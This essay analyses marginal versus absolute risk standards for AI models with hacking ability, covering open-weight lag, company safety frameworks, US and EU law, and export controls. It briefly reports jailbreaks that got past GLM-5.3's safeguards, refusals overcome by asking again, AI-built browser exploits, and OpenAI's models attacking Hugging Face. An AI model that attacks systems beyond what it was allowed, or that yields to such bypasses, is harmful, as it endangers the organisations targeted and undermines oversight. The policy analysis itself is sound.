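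The baseline also changed during the study. Two of the rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after an outside group had finished testing gpt-oss in biology, so those tests did not include them. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases that each add a little risk could otherwise reach a dangerous level.

### Fine-tuning a year later

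Newer evidence contradicts the finding that fine-tuning barely improves hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, built its August 2026 model, GLM-5.3, solely by fine-tuning its June model, GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's tests, the score on a benchmark for writing exploits rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws but hadn't expected its ability to exploit them to grow so much.

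A regulator who tested GLM-5.2 as released in June would have seen less than half of the capability its weights could support two months later. Few attackers could achieve the same gain, because Z.ai is a leading developer with a large collection of training tasks, though a hostile government might. The result is a good reason to make worst-case fine-tuning more ambitious than OpenAI's was, especially for models that already work well as agents.

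Z.ai recognised the danger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. But controls on an open-weight model don't last, and two weeks gives others little time to prepare.

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, since an attacker can't simply restore knowledge the model never learned. Moonshot AI says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still matched Mythos 5 in the British government's tests. This doesn't prove that filtering failed, because the model might have done even better with the data left in, but it was still very good at hacking. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues roughly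 halved some of the biological data in gpt-oss's training and found no clear effect on its scores.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed models that performed as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI uses its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates based on indexes that combine many benchmarks, including one for hacking.

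| Published | Source | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, but nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack. The October estimate is for GLM-5.3, which was then the best open-weight model at hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

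The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests.

A lag of a few months can also mean a wide gap in ability. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% at writing exploits, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The faster closed models improve, the wider the gap a given lag represents. If the length of hacking task closed models can complete doubles every eight months, a six-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the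 same lag means they can handle tasks 2.4 times as long.

Open models can become much more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind the leading closed models. They now have abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

### Open models in attackers' hands

Attackers are already using open models. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This fits the British warning about attack frameworks running on cheap open models.

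The bank attacks are evidence that the attacker used an open model, but they don't show that the model provided uplift. The attacker apparently didn't need the best open model available. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on the simulated networks, but a run cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2. If the attacker used V4-Pro or something like it, the model's price may have mattered more than its skill.

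Safeguards on open-weight models rarely hinder dangerous use. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI also reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and that it overcame DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again.

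*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but hadn't yet delivered to users. A human expert can do the same, but the low price makes it practical to try this with many more fixes. The experiment shows that an open-weight model can now do serious offensive work, though not how much more GLM-5.3 adds than a rival model would.

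### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, after their committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use them. They found that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States has no open alternative that competes on price and performance. Their main examples of companies using the models are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for work such as customer assistance and coding, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

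The chairs compare this with the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They think models will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. They recommend building up American open models and keeping Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

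The report combines two dangers that need different remedies. One is that American businesses come to depend on models whose developers are subject to the Chinese government's control. Restricting contractors' use of those models would reduce that danger. The other is that criminals use the models to attack people, and a rule for contractors won't stop a criminal from downloading one. An equally capable American open model wouldn't help with this either. A better or cheaper one could make the problem worse, though it would also help defenders.

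The chairs also write that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main evidence is an American developer's report that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier. That suggests a gap of a little under six months, while Barry's estimate is a little over. The chairs' claim that such a lag isn't safe is stronger, because five or six months is a short time for a hospital or water company that takes a year to replace old equipment.

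### If open models will catch up, why restrict closed ones?

Some people argue that restricting a closed model is pointless if anyone can download an equally good one a few months later. This argument came up during the Fable 5 dispute. While Fable 5 was offline, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

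It was too early to make that argument about Mythos's most dangerous skills, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than Opus 4.8, which was itself weaker than Mythos. The argument was much stronger for the minor flaws in Amazon's test, since the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already find them.

Restricting a closed model prevents some harm even when open models are sure to catch up. Suppose that releasing a closed model to everyone would add $20 million of harm a month, and that an equally capable open model will arrive in six months. Restricting the closed model prevents $120 million of harm, even if defenders do nothing with the time. If they use it to repair enough flaws to halve the later harm, they prevent another $10 million every month after the open model arrives. With a lag of only two weeks, the restriction would prevent less than $10 million of harm and leave little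 time for repairs. Its cost to legitimate users could then easily exceed the harm it prevented.

Fasano and colleagues credit the limited release of Mythos Preview with giving defenders this kind of head start, but many of the open-source flaws the model found are still unrepaired. The Firefox experiment also suggests that once attackers have a model like GLM-5.3, each published repair can help them attack people who haven't received it yet. A head start therefore helps most if repairs reach users before the open model is released.

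The argument also assumes that restrictions don't affect how fast open models improve. According to the House chairs, Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect large numbers of answers from American models and copy their abilities. If much of the progress of open models depends on this copying, tighter access to closed models could lengthen the lag. Z.ai's gains on exploits came from fine-tuning in environments that its own developers and agents built, which is evidence that copying doesn't account for all of the progress.

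Open models also help defenders whom closed ones leave out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's point is convincing for a company with Hugging Face's expertise, but Papadatos's objection applies to most of the organisations that attackers are likely to target.

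### Does one more open model matter?

Developers of open models can similarly argue that releasing their own new model adds little because attackers can already download others. This is true if the new model has the same capabilities, price and licence as the existing ones.

But models with the same overall score can differ in their ability to attack software. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 points on a general index of ability, while on the exploit benchmark GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Anyone who approved GLM-5.3 because Kimi K3 was already public would have missed this large increase. GLM-5.3 also completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result that the testing company Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

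A model can also add to the danger by being cheaper, even if it has no new skills. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. With $1,000, an attacker could run 80 such tasks on Claude or more than 3,500 on DeepSeek. A smaller model can add to the danger too, because an attacker can run it at home without leaving records with a hosting company, as they would if they rented a larger open model. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer trail the best models by a year or less.

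Ease of adaptation is harder to measure. Wallace and colleagues list it, along with how often a model makes things up, as something their test scores didn't cover. GLM-5.2's licence let anyone modify the model, and Z.ai's own success showed how much further training could do. So part of what a release adds depends on models that other people will build from it, which no test at release can measure directly. A developer can get closer by giving the new model and its main open rivals the same further training, then comparing their skills and running costs. That would be expensive, but the developer can only use the results if it makes the comparison before release, because the decision can't be reversed afterwards.

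## How company policies and laws apply the two standards

A developer's own safety policy mainly determines whether it has to compare a new model with competing models before release, and to a lesser extent the law does. Few of these policies and laws use only one standard. Many use a comparison to decide which dangers deserve attention, then set a fixed limit for the worst of them.

### OpenAI's two documents

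OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a marginal test. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021) and no frontier AI.

Each danger has two capability thresholds. In hacking, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Both are fixed capability limits that don't compare the model with other tools. For biology, OpenAI uses a frozen baseline. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices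 meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of 2021's tools.

The word "existing" makes the hacking threshold depend slightly on what other tools can already do. A model can't remove a bottleneck that free attack frameworks such as ARTEX have already removed.

An OpenAI model reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached that threshold. *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that it had. In the meantime OpenAI had slowed development, partly because of these results and partly because its models had attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training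 for its latest models, a longer hold on its largest planned run of that training, and monitoring that uses about 20% as much computation as the work it covers. In August OpenAI did not argue that Mythos 5 could already do similar things, though that argument would have been relevant under a marginal standard.

So the fixed line had real effects. But the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides for itself when it has done so. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

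In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and EU rules. OpenAI still treats the older framework as the foundation. The newer document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The older one requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

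The newer document's lowest hacking tier includes both a model whose help is equivalent to public resources and one that gives "material technical assistance" to active attacks using known methods. These models are very different under the marginal standard because only the second provides uplift, which could save a gang weeks of work.

### Vague words and a missing threshold

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' hacking thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Amazon's is the most explicitly marginal, because a model crosses it by giving a moderately skilled person "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it provides enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, which is close to the formula for marginal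 harm.

Meta's 2025 framework lists catastrophic outcomes. One is a model breaking into a fully patched company network by itself, which is an absolute test. Another is a model finding and exploiting critical flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, which depends on how fast defenders work. The framework reserves its highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so an equally capable rival model could take Meta's model out of that level.

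xAI's August 2025 framework measured compliance instead of capability. A model was acceptable if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This is the no-output rule with some tolerance, and the result depends heavily on how hard the testers try.

Anthropic's January entry covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. The company rewrote its policy in February. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the current policy doesn't include hacking among its four threats or set a threshold for it, although hacking drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else. This gap is odd, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block fills part of the gap, but it covers what users may ask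 for, not whether Anthropic should release a model at all.

Even the thresholds that exist are hard to apply. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" are ambiguous, and that developers must use their own judgment. Amazon's threshold gives no figure for hacking. Suppose a model raises the share of moderately skilled people who can find and exploit a valuable new flaw from 2% to 7%. The success rate has more than tripled, but the gain is only 5 percentage points. That gain wouldn't count as material under the rule Gupta and colleagues proposed for weapons plans, which requires a gain of at least 10% of the scale.

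Company policies also often fail to define in measurable terms how much total risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate, because the policies often used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several companies have since rewritten their policies, so the individual scores are out of date.

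### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to lower its requirements in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

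The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only slows one. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival blocks 20%. OpenAI could drop to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same clause could then do the same, leaving both only slightly more protective than the worst company. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

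The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights is arguably the situation the clause describes. The condition about overall risk should be the hardest to meet, because many people who use ChatGPT would never set up a large open-weight model themselves.

Until it rewrote its policy in February, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, on the ground that its own contribution to the risk would be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now puts its commitments about competitors in a separate appendix, and ties any delay of a dangerous model largely to whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its 2025 framework that it might adopt some protections only if other developers adopted similar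 ones.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's clause is the best of these because it sets conditions that outsiders can partly check, but a company that uses it still decides for itself whether it has met them.

### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law targets catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It sets a baseline by excluding risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

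Under this exclusion, a textbook counts as an alternative source but a rival's chatbot doesn't. A careless developer therefore can't lower the standard for everyone else just by releasing a model. The baseline can still move if someone posts a model's answer on a website, because the information then has a source other than a model.

The exclusion applies only to information, so it wouldn't cover an agent that hacks into a bank. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes hacking only when a model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight. In the attacks of autumn 2026, people picked the targets and supervised the agents, so such attacks might fall outside the definition however much damage they did.

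A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

New York's legislature took a different approach when it passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Under that version, a developer was responsible for harm someone else caused only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and it could have foreseen and prevented the harm. A court could find that these conditions were met even if the attacker could have used another model, much as courts can hold several asbestos mine operators liable for one person's cancer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, so California's baseline will probably apply in both states.

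The EU has a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code and written by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a step called "Similarly safe or safer models". Under the Code, a developer can skip some checks, such as outside evaluation, if its new model is no riskier than a reference model with acceptable risks. The developer must know the reference model well, including its safeguards, so it will usually be one of the developer's own. Like the European rail rule, the Code compares a product with something acceptable, so a developer can't justify its model by comparing it with a competitor's model that has unacceptable risks.

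The Code's security requirements, which are meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, don't apply to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, since a thief could download the better one instead. This marginal argument is sound if the open-weight model is better at every dangerous task, but a general index of ability can't show that.

The template's example threshold for hacking is absolute and unusually specific. A model meets it by succeeding half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Mythos Preview completed a much longer simulated attack in more than half of its attempts, so it would very probably have met this threshold. For biology, the template makes the test stricter by comparing a model with rivals' models. If it scores about as well as three named models whose developers had already added protections as a precaution,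 it should get similar protections unless new evidence shows it is less dangerous.

### Export controls

American export law has long had a marginal test, called foreign availability. A product meets it if a foreign source offers something of comparable quality, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. The Commerce Department then normally lifts the control, although the president can keep it for national security reasons.

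In 1996, President Clinton exempted encryption from this test. He declared in an executive order that exporting encryption products could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad. This was an openly absolute standard, but the government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on controlling exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls on software for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing it. Software already in the public domain was exempt. Security researchers objected that the controls also covered information they needed to share across borders to get flaws fixed. The US government proposed strict rules in 2015 and withdrew them after these objections. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people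 share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

These exemptions depend on the purpose of the exchange, not on what attackers already have. They resemble trusted access, and they protect defenders even when the shared material is new and dangerous. A marginal test would do so only if it counted the benefits of defence.

The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

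The order's legal basis is only partly known. One reported ground was the risk of foreign military intelligence users. Under its rules on such users, Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter, if it finds an unacceptable risk. This test is absolute because officials don't have to show that the users lack alternatives.

A foreign-availability test would have made most of Anthropic's evidence irrelevant. Anthropic said three models could find the same flaws, but only Kimi K2.7 is foreign. The other two are American, and the government could have restricted them too.

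The security experts' open letter wouldn't have helped much either. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes the experts as calling Anthropic's models "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, but also as saying that Chinese open-weight models are "only months behind" the best American ones. A model that is months behind isn't of comparable quality, so a control on Mythos 5 would probably have passed the test in June. It might well have failed in November, once Kimi K3.1 Pro was available.

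Published software generally falls outside American export controls, so the department would struggle to restrict an open-weight model as it restricted Fable 5.

### Moves towards fixed limits

Several proposals from late 2026 rely less on comparison. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November, proposes fixed hazard levels.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) followed in December. Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and it wants legislators to set up graduated powers in advance. Governments would begin by demanding information, testing and safeguards, and could later restrict a developer's access to computing power or impose stronger public control. For AI systems that do AI research by themselves, Microsoft proposes limits that tighten as the systems become more autonomous. For other dangerous capabilities,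 it calls only for a conversation about whether to place the worst of them off-limits.

Choosing which models to test would still involve comparing them with others, because Microsoft requires testing for "frontier-defining" models, and whether a model defines the frontier depends on what other models can do. An open-weight model with the same abilities as a frontier-defining model, but released six months later, might not have to be tested, even though nobody could withdraw it.

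Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had voluntarily paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This is an absolute test, because it depends on how well Anthropic's filters work, not on what attackers can download elsewhere. By the marginal standard, the pause prevents less misuse the closer open-weight models are to Anthropic's in capability.

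Anthropic once had a binding version of this idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the research centre GovAI, reports that the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise when it rewrote the policy in February, so it can end the current pause whenever it decides that its filters are good enough.

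### Who makes the comparison?

The table covers the policies and laws above. The entries for Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta reflect their policies in January 2026, and the entry for xAI reflects its policy in August 2025.

| Instrument | Standard for hacking, unless noted | Baseline named | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Absolute; marginal for biology | 2021 tools, for biology | OpenAI's leaders |
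| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Marginal in the lowest tier, absolute in the highest | Public resources | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy | No threshold | None | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's policy | Marginal | None | Google DeepMind |
| Meta's policy | Absolute outcomes, but "uniquely enable" at the highest level | None | Meta |
| xAI's policy | Absolute | None | xAI |
| Amazon's policy | Marginal | Public research and tools | Amazon |
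| SB 53 | Fixed level of harm, with an exclusion | Public information from sources other than AI models | Developers, with state enforcement |
| RAISE Act | Expected to follow SB 53 | Probably the same | Developers, with state enforcement |
| EU Code of Practice | Fixed tiers, with comparisons that can lighten the duties | An acceptable reference model, or an open-weight model for security | Developers, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
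| Foreign availability | Marginal | Comparable foreign products | Commerce Department, subject to the president |
| Wassenaar controls | Absolute, with exemptions for defenders | Software in the public domain | Member governments |
| June 2026 order | Apparently absolute | None made public | Commerce Department |
| November hazard levels (proposal) | Absolute | None | NIST and other agencies |
| Microsoft's proposal | Graduated limits | Other leading models, when choosing what to test | Governments |
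| Anthropic's release pause | Absolute | None | Anthropic |

In the company policies that use a marginal test, the developer chooses which rival models to compare against, runs the comparison and benefits if the result is lenient. For foreign availability, a company can submit evidence, but the Commerce Department assesses it. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models could have been a starting point for a foreign availability assessment, but the department has never published one.
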